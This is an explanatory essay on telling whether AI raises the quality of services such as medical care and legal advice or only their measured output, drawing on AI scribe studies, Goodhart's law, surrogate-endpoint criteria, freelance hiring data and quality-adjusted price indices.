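# How to tell whether AI improves the quality of a service or only its measured output

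## What service quality is and why throughput stands in for it

Service providers such as clinics, law offices and debt advice lines can count the people they handle far more easily than they can find out whether those people are better off as a result. Health researchers and economists were working on this problem decades before generative AI arrived, but AI makes it more pressing. Software that drafts notes, letters and answers can raise the counts within months, while its effect on patients and clients takes longer to show and could be good or bad.

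An AI scribe is a program that listens to a medical visit and drafts the note. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,565 physicians at UCSF Health, the hospital system of the University of California, San Francisco, from January 2023 to April 2025. It compared the change in weekly figures for the 698 who adopted a scribe with the change among their colleagues over the same weeks. Adopters handled 0.80 more visits a week (margin of error 0.05 to 1.56). They also billed 1.81 more relative value units, the points that Medicare, the US public insurer mainly for older people, uses to weight each service when it sets payment. UCSF puts these gains at 2.8% for visits and 5.8% for billing units. A study of five US hospitals, co-led by UCSF investigators, found a gain of half a visit a week, which Mass General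 Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* describes as a slight increase in productivity.

The extra visits could mean several things. Doctors who no longer type during the visit may listen better, catch more problems and still have time for another patient, in which case the count understates the improvement. They may give the same care in less time. They may be hurrying, or signing notes they have barely read, and so giving worse care to more people. Or the clinic may be filling its new slots with routine follow-ups, so that it sees more people without anyone working faster or better. That would be a change in case mix, meaning how easy or hard a service's cases are in a given period.

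Holmgren and colleagues controlled for case mix as far as their records allowed, using whether a patient was new and a standard score of other illnesses. But that score depends on the diagnoses on file, and a scribe may well change which diagnoses are recorded. They tracked visits, billing units and refused insurance claims, none of which measures how patients fared. Doctors also chose whether to adopt the scribe, so adopters may differ from other doctors in ways the comparison misses.

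Going by UCSF's percentages, extra visits explain roughly half of the extra billing units, and higher billing per visit explains the rest. Holmgren and colleagues could not tell whether doctors were delivering more care or whether coding intensity had risen, meaning that bills listed more diagnoses and services, or more serious ones, for the same patients. According to the short paper *Policy brief*, the business case for AI scribes rests increasingly on revenue from more intensive coding. Bruce (2026) reports in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* that the Peterson Health Technology Institute has concluded that AI scribes and billing tools are raising health care costs.

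### Structure, process and outcome

Throughput is the number of units of service, such as visits, tickets or documents, that a worker or organisation handles in a given time. Service quality is how much better off the person served is than they would have been without the service. Nobody can observe this difference directly, because the same patient cannot both have a visit and go without it. Managers often use throughput as a proxy for the value of a service, that is, as an easily measured substitute for the quantity that matters.

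Health researchers usually sort measures of quality into structure, process and outcome, three headings from Donabedian's 1966 paper *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (reprinted as Donabedian, 2005). Structure covers the setting, meaning facilities, equipment, staff qualifications and organisation. *Types of Health Care Quality Measures*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), gives as examples the ratio of providers to patients and whether a clinic uses electronic records. Whether a clinic uses an AI scribe would also be a structural measure. Donabedian objected to structural measures because the link between good equipment and good care is often not well established, and this objection applies to scribes too.

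A process measure shows whether the provider took the right steps. AHRQ's examples include the share of people with diabetes who had their blood sugar tested. An outcome measure shows what happened to the person served, such as death after surgery or an infection caught in hospital. The scheme fits other services fairly well. For a housing advice line, the number of caseworkers per client is structure, filing a tenant's defence before the deadline is process, and the tenant still having a home a year later is outcome. A count of calls answered fits none of these categories, since it shows only that some process took place.

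Donabedian regarded outcomes as the "ultimate validators" of medical care but gave several reasons to use them cautiously. A researcher may choose the wrong outcome, such as survival when the illness cripples but does not kill. Factors other than care also affect outcomes, and a bad outcome does not show where the fault lay. He considered process measures less final, but thought they could be used to judge the narrower question of whether the doctor practised medicine properly given what was known.

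Some definitions of quality lean towards that narrower question. The US Institute of Medicine's 1990 definition, which the review *Primary care team and its association with quality of care* recounts, covers both whether care makes desired outcomes more likely and whether it is consistent with current professional knowledge. A 1988 paper by Donabedian, which the blog Healthcare Economist quotes, goes further and counts care that followed the best practice of its day as good even if the outcome for the patient was disastrous. This seems right for a single case. But bad luck averages out over thousands of cases, so if a practice follows its rules and people are no better off, something is wrong with the rules.

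A weakness of process measures is that they mostly come from written records. Donabedian asked whether an assessor who reads the chart is rating the care or the chart. In one hospital he discussed, the pathologist had reported an overgrowth of the womb lining in 60 to 65 per cent of tissue samples, but re-examination put the true figure between 5 and 8 per cent. In another study, interviews with the attending doctors led assessors to change their verdict in 12.6 per cent of cases. An AI scribe writes the record, so a clinic that adopts one may score better on every measure drawn from its notes even if the visits stay the same. Other proxies can fail in the same way when AI produces what managers count.

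### Why care, advice and legal work resist measurement

The results of a service often appear late. Donabedian wrote that the relevant ones may take decades. Legal work can take even longer, because a will is tested only after the client dies, and a badly drafted clause does no harm until the parties have a dispute. By then the clinic or law firm will have replaced its software several times, and the evidence will be about a tool that nobody uses anymore.

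Results also depend on the client. Donabedian's 1988 paper assigned patients and their families part of the responsibility for the success or failure of care, and noted that outcomes reflect every contribution to it, including the patient's. A tenant, for example, may ignore the letter an adviser drafted. Clients of an excellent adviser who takes desperate cases will lose their homes more often than clients of a mediocre adviser who takes easy ones, so comparing raw outcomes can rank the two advisers wrongly. Risk adjustment uses statistical models to correct for differences between patients, but AHRQ warns that the methods are still evolving and that poor adjustment can produce misleading figures. The goal is attribution, which means finding the share of a change in outcomes that the service caused, and this is harder than measuring the change.

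Buyers often cannot judge the quality of a service they have bought. *Physician Rating Websites*, a study of whether patients can tell a good doctor, sets Donabedian's scheme beside an economist's division of goods into search, experience and credence properties. Patients can compare the premises before they visit (search). They find out how long they wait and how the doctor speaks to them by going (experience). They may never learn whether the diagnosis was right, just as a client may never learn whether a different lawyer would have won. They have to take these things on trust (credence). In most markets, a supplier whose product gets worse loses customers or has to cut its price, so the price carries some information about quality. It carries much less when customers cannot detect the decline.

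Throughput has none of these drawbacks. The booking system reports it daily at no extra cost, and many payers pay by volume. Even when organisations publish quality measures, they tend to choose ones that are easier to collect. According to AHRQ, most measures used in public reporting on health care are process measures.

### How a price index turns spending into output

National statisticians face the same difficulty on a larger scale. They know roughly how much a country spends on health care or legal services, and they want to know how much service the money bought. To find the growth in real output, they divide the growth in spending by the growth in a price index, which tracks the cost of the same thing over time. Economists call this deflating, and they call the index a deflator.

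Suppose patients and insurers pay a clinic $1,000,000 one year and $1,200,000 the next, while the price of a visit rises from $100 to $110. Spending has grown by a factor of 1.20 and the price by a factor of 1.10, so real output is up about 9% (1.20 / 1.10 ≈ 1.09). The number of visits has grown by the same proportion, from 10,000 to about 10,909.

The calculation assumes that a visit is the same product in both years. If the visit has changed, the statistician should compare this year's $110 with what an equally good visit would have cost last year.

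| This year's visit | Price index | Real output |
|---|---|---|
| Just as good as last year's | 110 ÷ 100 = 1.10 | up 9% |
| Better, equal to one that would have cost $110 last year | 110 ÷ 110 = 1.00 | up 20% |
| Worse, equal to one that would have cost $90 last year | 110 ÷ 90 = 1.22 | down 2% |

Spending, the price on the bill and the number of visits are the same in all three rows. The rows differ only in the judgement about quality, which determines whether the clinic's output grew by a fifth or shrank. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, notes that for information technology in general, an error in the deflator carries directly into measured real output.

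The AI industry shows how much a quality adjustment can change measured output. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that US spending on AI computing grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025. To deflate the part spent on running models for users, it uses the lowest price of a model with a given benchmark score, which fell by about 94% a year after allowing for longer answers. With that deflator and another for training new models, output grew by more than 2000% a year. The quality adjustment accounts for the difference between the two growth rates. Korinek and McKelvey concede that nobody knows how well benchmark gains translate into economic value, and one might have the same doubt about counts of visits.

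### Undercounting and overcounting

An organisation's counts can rise while its service gets worse, and official statistics can stay flat while a service gets better, because both treat every visit, call or document as the same product. Diaz (2026), in *Healthcare productivity has stalled for 25 years. Can AI fix it?*, describes a long stagnation in US health care. Flat measured productivity could mean that the sector has not improved, or that treatments have improved while statisticians went on pricing visits and tests. Some economists therefore prefer to price the treatment of a whole illness.

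The Cambridge economists Coyle and Poquiz (2025) are among those who think that statistics undercount AI's benefits. In *Making AI Count*, they argue that official data barely reflect AI's effects on the quality of services and the way firms work. They also argue that AI products often improve with no change in price, so the usual deflators miss the improvement. They want statistics that measure tasks and outcomes.

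*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimated some of the missing value by asking samples of US chatbot users whether they would give up the tools for a month in exchange for a sum that varied at random between $1 and $500. It estimated that the tools were worth $116 billion a year to American users in July 2025 and $172 billion in March 2026, most of it outside GDP because most users pay little or nothing. The researchers acknowledge that the offers were hypothetical, and the average valuation in 2026 ($124.50 a month) was more than ten times the median. The estimates also have a problem as a measure of quality, because they reflect what users believe the tools are worth. A person who has taken bad legal advice from a chatbot without discovering it would still ask a high price to give up the chatbot.

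Corrado (2025), in *Review of “Making AI Count”*, does not accept that the existing statistics will fail, and replies that total factor productivity, the growth in output that growth in labour and capital cannot explain, will capture AI's cost reductions as it did those of earlier technologies. That seems right for costs, but total factor productivity reflects better quality only if the price index accounts for it. Corrado agrees with Coyle and Poquiz that outcome measures and quality-adjusted prices are needed.

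Andreassen, a professor emeritus at the Norwegian School of Economics, argues that labour productivity rewards any change that cuts time and cost, even if customers end up less safe or less well served. This measure also leaves out work that a firm passes to its customers, who now fill in the forms, upload the documents and work out the rules themselves. In *Position*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) argue that adopting AI does not guarantee higher productivity. They add that an organisation that measures itself by documents produced or code rewritten will record large gains, because AI multiplies those outputs.

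Andreassen was answering Brynjolfsson, who also holds that AI is now visible in the ordinary statistics and puts US productivity growth in 2025 at around 2.7%. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* points out that the data are noisy, that spending on AI infrastructure may account for the growth, and that Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, prefers a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. It shows growth of 0.2% over a year, against a headline annualised rate of 1.8% for the last quarter of 2025. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), who are Federal Reserve Board staff, also found little effect so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they judge that the recent pickup in productivity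 mostly reflects factors that predate generative AI. All of these figures rely on existing price indices and inherit any errors those indices make in accounting for quality. They help estimate AI's effect on measured output but are weak evidence about whether people are better served.

The two camps can both be right, since both errors can occur in one clinic in the same year. If doctors with scribes shorten their visits, a patient with four chronic illnesses may get less out of a visit than before, and the visit count won't show it. If the same clinic can now see a feverish child the same day instead of the following week, that is a real gain, but an index that weights every visit equally won't reflect it.

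## Why a good proxy can stop working once AI does the work

A proxy is useful only while it correlates with what matters. If careful doctors write long notes, a manager who looks only at word counts will still pick out the careful doctors fairly often. That link can break when someone rewards long notes and doctors start writing for the reward, a problem that economists and social scientists have studied since the 1970s. It can also break when a new tool makes long notes easy for every doctor to write, careful or not. Word counts then no longer show who is careful, even if nobody is trying to look good.

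### Paying for the measurable part of a job

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides her effort between several tasks, only some of which her employer can measure. A debt adviser, for example, might choose between answering more calls and working on the hard cases she already has, and find the two equally tiring. If her employer pays a bonus for each call and nothing for casework, she gains by spending every hour on the phone. She will do both only if an hour of either brings her the same reward. An employer who needs the casework done but cannot measure it may therefore do best to pay a flat salary with no bonus, even if calls are easy to count. This result holds only if the tasks compete for the same hours and the adviser will do a reasonable day's work without a bonus. Where one task helps with the other, a bonus for the measured one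 can improve both.

If an AI tool halves the time a call takes, an adviser on a bonus per call earns twice as much in bonuses for each hour on the phone, and she has more reason than before to neglect the hard cases. A salaried adviser has no such reason and may well spend the saved time on them. If the model is right, the same software could raise quality in one organisation and lower it in another that pays differently.

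Dialysis centres, which clean the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, show how much output a provider can gain by neglecting an unmeasured task. In the mid-2000s, Medicare paid them about $135 a session, regardless of quality. Staff have to disinfect each station between patients, and a centre that hurries this step can treat more patients but exposes them to blood infections. Using records of US centres from 2004 to 2008, Grieco and McDevitt (2015) estimated in *Productivity and Quality in Health Care* that a centre could treat roughly 1.6% more patients with the same staff and machines if it let its infection rate rise by one percentage point, from an average of about 12.5%.

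A plain comparison of centres gives a gain of under 0.3%, because well-run centres tend to have both more patients and fewer infections. Grieco and McDevitt got the larger figure by inferring each centre's underlying productivity from its hiring decisions and using death rates as a second, noisy measure of quality. That figure depends on their model, but the bias they correct for is common, and a firm that compares its own branches will face it too.

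Grieco and McDevitt also roughly estimate the trade-off in money. To prevent one infection a year, the typical centre has to give up about 1.5 patient-years of treatment, worth around $75,000. An infection leads to about $25,000 in hospital costs and the loss of 1.8 expected years of life, which they value at $92,000, so preventing one is worth about $117,000 to society. The centre bears the cost but gets little of the benefit. They admit that the calculation is speculative. They valued a year of life at $50,000, while published estimates run from $24,000 to $428,000. At $24,000, the benefit would be about $69,000, less than the cost.

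Inspection seems to help, because infection rates rose by about 0.15 percentage points for each year since a centre's last state inspection. In 2012 Medicare began to cut payments to centres that missed targets for haemoglobin and for the removal of urea from the blood, but it left infection rates out of the scheme. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests that this could lead centres to neglect infections, but Grieco and McDevitt's data end too early to show whether it did.

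### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975, Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. He was writing about money supply targets. The psychologist Donald Campbell similarly argued that the more a social statistic counts in decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was school test scores.

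*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the failures covered by these two laws into four types. The mildest is regressional. A manager who promotes the highest scorers picks people who were partly lucky, so their later work will be good, but not quite as good as their scores suggested. In the extremal variant, a relation that held over the usual range fails outside it. For example, the length of notes may track care closely between 200 and 400 words but not at 2,000. In the causal variant, the proxy and the goal go together only because something else produces both. Careful examination leads to both long notes and recovery, so ordering staff to write longer notes will not help patients recover. In the adversarial variant, people who know the measure arrange to score well on it, as when a help desk closes tickets and tells customers to open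 new ones.

AI can produce the causal and extremal failures without any dishonesty, because it lengthens the note without making the examination more thorough and can push the proxy to levels nobody has seen before. Managers tend to think first of cheating, which is also mostly what Campbell had in mind.

### When a substitute may replace the real endpoint

Drug trials often use a quick measure, such as blood pressure, in place of a slow one, such as strokes, so medical statisticians have a stricter test for proxies. Ross Prentice proposed in 1989 that a substitute is valid if testing whether the treatment changes it is also a valid test of whether the treatment changes the real outcome. His working criteria are that the treatment affects both the substitute and the real outcome, that the substitute predicts the real outcome, and that the substitute captures the treatment's whole effect on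 that outcome. The last condition is P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S), where T is the real outcome, S is the substitute and Z is the treatment. It means that once a researcher knows a patient's blood pressure, knowing which drug the patient took should not improve the prediction.

That last condition is the hardest to meet, and it fails whenever the treatment affects the patient by some other route. Doctors used to give heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats predict sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo in patients whose irregular heartbeats had responded to treatment. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

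Even a strong correlation between proxy and outcome is therefore not enough. Prentice's test also applies to a proxy paired with a specific treatment, so a proxy that passes for one drug may fail for another. If we think of an AI tool as the treatment, a measure that worked well when people did the work has not yet passed the test for the AI.

### An invented clinic

Many proxies for service quality worked because the same effort produced both the proxy and the quality. A doctor who asked more questions, for example, had more to write down. More generally, in Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling, which he developed for education and hiring, a signal is informative if good performers can produce it more easily than poor ones. AI can make the signal equally easy for both to produce.

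Suppose a clinic handles 100 visits a week, half of them thorough and half hurried. After a thorough visit, 80% of patients recover within a month, compared with 60% after a hurried one. Doctors type their own notes, and for simplicity, every thorough visit produces a note of more than 300 words and every hurried visit a shorter one. The clinic then buys an AI scribe that writes more than 300 words for 90% of visits, however thorough they were. Because the clinic is paid by the visit, doctors also speed up, and only 30% of visits are now thorough.

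| | Before the scribe | After the scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough visits per 100 | 50 | 30 |
| Long notes per 100 | 50 | 90 |
| Recovery after a long note | 80% | 66% |
| Recovery after a short note | 60% | 66% |
| Recovery, all patients | 70% | 66% |

A manager who applied the old relation to the new notes would expect 78% of patients to recover, but the true figure has fallen to 66%. Prentice's last condition also fails, because patients with long notes recover less often after adoption than before.

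If the scribe instead freed doctors to pay more attention, so that 70 visits in 100 were thorough, recovery would rise to 74%, but there would still be the same 90 long notes. The notes may still be useful to the next doctor who reads them, but their word counts no longer show whether visits have improved or declined.

### Job applications and conference papers

The best real-world evidence of this comes from hiring. On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses the site's internal records for about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. An AI model scored the proposals from 0 to 18, mainly for how closely each one was tailored to the job. Its scores differed from a human reader's by no more than two human readers' scores differed from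 each other. Click records showed how long most workers spent reading the post and writing their proposal.

Galdin and Silbert found that before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, workers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it better, and this held when they compared proposals by the same worker. A tailoring score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, when the average bid was $149. Employers were right to value tailoring, since among workers who were hired, the same difference in score went with a chance about five percentage points higher of finishing with a five-star rating.

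After March 2024, one standard deviation in the score was worth only $15, and the score no longer predicted a five-star finish. The time a worker spent on a proposal still predicted a five-star finish almost as well as before, but employers cannot see that time. Proposals written with the site's own AI tool averaged 11.9 points, against 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT, and the AI-written proposals that took longer scored lower. Scores varied more than before, but employers could no longer learn about the worker from the differences.

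Other things also changed between the two periods, including the number of applications per job, which more than doubled. Galdin and Silbert have ratings only for workers who were hired, and there are only 1,659 such hires in the later period. Their figures on who loses come from a simulation of the earlier market with proposals removed. In that simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

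Employers turned to workers' track records instead. The value they placed on a one-standard-deviation better reputation score rose from $28 to $46. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) also reports that employers on the site now give more weight to past work there, which AI distorts less. But Galdin and Silbert estimate that a worker's visible record explains only about 3% of the variation in ability, so it is a poor proxy.

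Experiments have found similar but smaller effects. Columbia Business School reports that applicants' use of generative AI made evaluators 4 to 9% worse at telling skilled candidates from weaker ones. According to *Labor market signals* (2026), AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not get them more interviews, because the improvements were in standard passages that matter little to recruiters.

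A research paper used to be good evidence that its authors understood the work, since they could hardly have written it otherwise. STOC is a leading conference in theoretical computer science, where papers consist largely of proofs. The organisers of its 2027 meeting write in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. They now require a video in which an author explains the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should run for 20 to 30 minutes with the speaker visible. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

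The public list of STOC submissions has 1,665 papers, against about 800 at each of the two previous meetings. The committee calls its rules experiments, and nobody yet knows how well the videos work. An author could rehearse an AI-written script, but the video is informative because doing so for half an hour takes real effort. Asking authors about their AI use seems to have worked badly at the AI conference NeurIPS (2026), which found their declarations insufficient for its position papers and has begun to audit how they produced the papers.

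### Does automation follow what can be measured?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that whether machines take over a task used to depend on whether it was routine, and now depends on whether it can be measured. In the paper's model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly, while the cost of checking the result stays high because checking takes human time. Firms therefore have reason to deploy AI where automation is cheap, even if checking the result is expensive. The output then satisfies the measured proxies but misses what people wanted, a result Catalini and colleagues call "counterfeit utility".

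The cover letters fit this account only in part. Nobody was measuring how well proposals matched job posts when workers began using AI to write them, so people can hand a task to AI before anyone has a metric for it. Catalini and colleagues note that the first popular AI systems clustered where people can check the output in seconds. But a quick look at a cover letter, a medical note or a letter of legal advice shows whether it reads well and seldom whether its claims are true. People seem to automate tasks whose output they can quickly accept, which is a wider and more worrying category than tasks whose output they can measure.

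Catalini and colleagues also argue that AI extends what can be measured, and Galdin and Silbert's hiring study supports them on this point. It used a model to score about 1.6 million proposals on nine criteria, which Galdin and Silbert say would have been infeasible with human readers. Polished writing can sway AI graders too, so the new measures need the same scrutiny as the old ones.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. In their own tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers that leading AI agents had produced. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, finds that papers made almost entirely by AI and comparable to those at major theory conferences are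 becoming more frequent. The two findings seem to conflict, but they are compatible if proofs count as verifiable work, as they probably should, since the agents that Kapoor and colleagues tested were doing open-ended AI research. Still, judgments from a few expert reviewers are slow and coarse, so the gap could narrow for some time before it showed in them.

Most services mix tasks that are easy to check, such as a solicitor filing a defence on time, with tasks that are hard to check, such as helping the client understand her options. An organisation that tests its AI only on deadlines and forms may get excellent scores and learn very little about whether the AI gives good advice.

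### Revalidating a proxy

An organisation can recheck a proxy after AI arrives by following a random sample of cases to the real outcome and seeing whether the proxy still predicts it. Galdin and Silbert in effect did this when they compared scores with completed jobs. They found that one proxy had stopped working but another, time spent, still worked.

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) models how direct checking affects the correlation between a score and true quality. The model was written for scientific papers but is easy to apply to services. Let q be the share of judgement that rests on direct checks, and r the variance of the proxy's errors divided by the variance of true quality. The correlation is 1/√(1 + (1 − q)²r). With r = 4, it is 0.45 with no checks and 0.71 when q is one half. The formula applies when each item's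 score blends a check and a proxy. If an organisation instead checks half its cases fully and leaves the rest to the proxy, (1 − q) replaces (1 − q)² and the correlation is only 0.58 for the same r.

Checking also changes incentives. In the same model, an author divides effort between sound work and a good appearance. The return on appearance is (1 − q)γ, and AI raises γ by making polish easier. If that return exceeds the return on the first bit of sound work, the author does best by doing no sound work. An organisation can offset the rise in γ by raising q.

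You et al. assume that a check reveals the truth, which is reasonable for a proof but much less so for legal or medical work whose results take years to appear. Revalidation also goes out of date, because by Prentice's reasoning a new version of the AI is a new treatment, and perhaps a new bonus scheme is too.

Where outcomes arrive quickly, though, this check can take little effort. In the invented clinic, follow-up calls to about 400 patients after adoption would usually be enough to show that the 20-point gap in recovery between long and short notes had disappeared. Detecting the fall in recovery from 70% to 66% would take about 2,100 patients before adoption and the same number after.

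## Adjusting prices for quality by features and by cost

An organisation can check its own proxies by following a sample of cases to their outcomes. Statisticians who compile national price indices rarely see outcomes, so they must judge quality from what sellers can tell them, mostly prices, features and costs. Economists developed the methods for doing this largely on goods such as cars and computers, whose buyers can see most of what they are getting. These methods are less reliable for medical care or legal advice.

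### Following the same item

The simplest approach is a matched-model index, which tracks the price of each item on sale in both periods and averages the changes. As long as a product stays the same, any change in its price is a true price change.

*Producing Quality Adjusted Hospital Price Indexes* (Matsumoto, 2021) describes what the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which compiles the country's official price indices, can do when an item in its sample disappears. If the old version and its replacement were on sale together for a time, BLS staff can treat the whole price difference between them as a difference in quality. Otherwise, they can assume that the price moved in line with the prices of similar products. Suppose a law firm replaces a $300 contract review with a much better one, also at $300, after selling both for a month. With the first method, BLS staff would treat the two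 reviews as equal in quality because their prices were the same, so the price index would not reflect the improvement.

Items that disappear also tend to differ from items that stay. Pakes (2003), in *A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indexes with an Application to PC's*, points out that products often disappear because something better has reduced their value. A matched-model index drops these products just when their prices should fall, and averages price changes only for the products that remain. About 85% of personal computer models in the late 1990s disappeared within a year. Pakes estimated that quality-adjusted computer prices fell by 15 to 19% a year between 1995 and 1999, while matched-model indices for the same years showed almost no change.

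### Pricing the features

Pakes got the larger figure from a hedonic index, which uses regression to put a price on each of a product's features. Griliches, the economist who popularised the method in the early 1960s, later called the idea obvious and said that many people had rediscovered it. He traced it back to Fred Waugh's 1928 thesis on vegetable prices. The word "hedonic" comes from Andrew Court of the US Automobile Manufacturers Association. In *Hedonic Price Indexes with Automotive Examples* (1939), Court argued that price indices had developed around raw materials whose specifications hardly changed, and that complicated, fast-improving goods such as cars posed a new problem. Goodman judges in *Andrew Court and the Invention of Hedonic Price Analysis* (1998) that Court's analysis still holds up well. In 1974 Sherwin Rosen supplied a theory of how competition between buyers and sellers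 sets the prices of features.

A common form of the regression is

log p = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + δₜ + ε

where p is the price of one item and the x's are its features. Each β is the effect of a feature on the log of the price, δₜ is the effect of selling in period t, and ε is whatever the features do not explain. The change in δ from one period to the next is the price change for an item whose features have stayed the same.

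Suppose a researcher collects the prices of several hundred contract reviews sold over two years. In the first year, a ten-page review that takes five days and has no senior lawyer's sign-off costs $200. The regression gives these invented results:

| Change | Coefficient | Effect on price |
|---|---|---|
| Ten more pages | 0.405 | up 50% |
| Next-day return instead of five days | 0.223 | up 25% |
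| Sign-off by a senior lawyer | 0.470 | up 60% |
| Second year instead of first | −0.223 | down 20% |

In the first year, the typical review covers 20 pages, takes five days and has no senior lawyer's sign-off, so it costs 200 × 1.5 = $300. In the second year, the typical review is the same length but takes one day and has a senior lawyer's sign-off, so it costs 300 × 1.25 × 1.6 × 0.8 = $480. The average bill has risen by 60%, although a review with the same features costs 20% less than it did in the first year.

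If clients buy 1,000 reviews in each year, their spending also rises by 60%. A statistician who divides spending growth by the rise in the average bill will conclude that real output has not grown. Dividing by the hedonic index instead gives 1.60 / 0.80 = 2.00, so real output has doubled although the number of reviews is the same.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses hedonic regressions mainly to value changes to individual product features. Its *Hedonic Models in the Producer Price Index* (2011) gives the example of a desktop computer that still costs $1,000 after its maker has raised the memory from 2.5 to 4 gigabytes. A regression on 2,022 desktops valued each gigabyte at $25.77, so the extra memory is worth $38.66, and the quality-adjusted price has fallen by about 3.9%.

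The formula above assumes that each feature has the same effect on price in every period. Pakes tested this assumption for computers and rejected it, especially for the year when the much faster Pentium II processor took over the market. AI would probably cause a similar change in the pricing of contract reviews by making next-day return cheap. A researcher would then need to re-estimate the regression every year or over short windows.

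### Why the index is an upper bound

Pakes proved that, under fairly general conditions, a hedonic index is an upper bound on the true change in the cost of living. For example, if the price of a review falls from $300 to $240 and other prices do not change, a client who bought one in the first year could lose $60 of income and still buy everything she bought before. She may now prefer something else, such as a next-day review, but she will only switch if it makes her better off, so she could lose at least $60, and perhaps much more, without being worse off than she was. Her cost of living has therefore fallen by at least as much as the index shows. If the old review is no longer on sale, the argument needs a further condition, which a close substitute will usually satisfy.

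Pakes warned that the bound may be far from the truth. Some people valued the portability of the first laptops at far more than the extra they paid for it, and a hedonic index counts none of that gain. It also ignores the benefit of a wider choice of varieties. So a hedonic index will tend to understate improvement if buyers know what they are getting and pay for it themselves.

Economists can also infer quality from sales. If a new product takes a large share of spending from rivals at the same price, buyers presumably think it is better. *Quality Adjustment at Scale* (Ehrlich, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2021) compared these demand-based indices with hedonic ones on item-level sales data and found quality improvements across many consumer goods. Clinics and law firms seldom have comparable data, and the approach relies just as heavily on buyers being good judges.

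### When prices do not reveal value

Patients with insurance often have little reason to weigh the price against the benefit. *Are Medical Care Prices Still Declining?* (Dauda, Dunn and Hall, 2020) gives the example of a treatment that costs $1,000 and is worth $500 to the patient. A patient whose insurer covers 90% pays $100, so it makes sense to accept the treatment. A hedonic regression would treat it as a better product than the cheaper one it replaced, though it costs society twice what it is worth. Pakes's bound no longer holds, and the index may overstate improvement. Making patients pay more does not necessarily solve the problem. Dauda and colleagues cite a study in which people who moved to a plan with high out-of-pocket costs cut back on high-value and low-value care at the same rate.

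A regression can also go wrong when it omits an important feature. In *Hedonic Price Indexes with Unobserved Product Characteristics, and Application to PC's*, Benkard and Bajari (2003) found that leaving out only the processor's benchmark score caused a large bias in a computer price index, though a statistical correction could remove most of the bias. In the BLS regression, one company's desktops sold for $805 less than otherwise similar machines, which the agency thinks may reflect factors such as name recognition and buyer loyalty.

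This problem is worse for services, because clients will not pay for quality they cannot detect. Even a researcher who measured how many dangerous clauses each review caught would find a coefficient near zero on that measure. The features that clients can see may also stop indicating quality. A senior lawyer who signs AI-drafted reviews after a quick glance still provides a "senior sign-off", and the invented index above would still count it as a 60% better product.

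Including a feature in the regression can also be a mistake. When patients switch from a branded drug to a nearly identical generic, they get the same treatment for less money, and a price index ought to fall. But if the regression includes "generic" as a feature, it treats the generic as a different and lesser product, and the index leaves out the saving. Dauda and colleagues note that the same happens if "inpatient" is a feature and treatment moves out of hospital wards.

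A statistician who prices AI services will repeatedly have to choose whether to list "done by AI" as a feature. If she lists it and the AI's reviews are as good as a lawyer's, the index will miss a real fall in price. If she leaves it out and the AI's reviews are worse, the index will count the decline in quality as a saving. If a four-cent AI consultation replaced a doctor's visit, this choice would determine almost the entire measured change in price. She cannot settle it from price data, because the right choice depends on how clients and patients fare.

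### Valuing quality at what it cost to add

Where producers can supply the figures, BLS staff usually value an improvement at what it cost to make. The Bureau of Labor Statistics illustrates this cost-based method, which it calls the resource cost method, with a steel nail. A manufacturer replaces a plain nail that sold for $1.25 with a galvanised one, which resists rust, at $2.00. Galvanising adds 50 cents to the cost of each nail. The quality-adjusted price ratio is

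(new price − cost of the improvement) / old price = (2.00 − 0.50) / 1.25 = 1.20

so the true price increase is 20%, not 60%.

For cars, the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks manufacturers what each change cost them, including research, assembly and their usual mark-up. It adjusts for changes that affect qualities such as safety, durability or comfort and ignores those that affect only appearance. When a manufacturer removes a standard feature, the agency counts the saving as a loss of quality, which raises the index. According to its guidelines, new technology sometimes brings "recognizably better quality at no increase in cost", but the adjustment does not include such gains.

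In medicine these gains can be very large. Dauda and colleagues mention aspirin after a heart attack, which costs almost nothing and may greatly improve the patient's chance of survival. Even when quality does cost something, a cost-based index would count only that cost, which may be well below the benefit, as it probably was for infection control in Grieco and McDevitt's dialysis centres.

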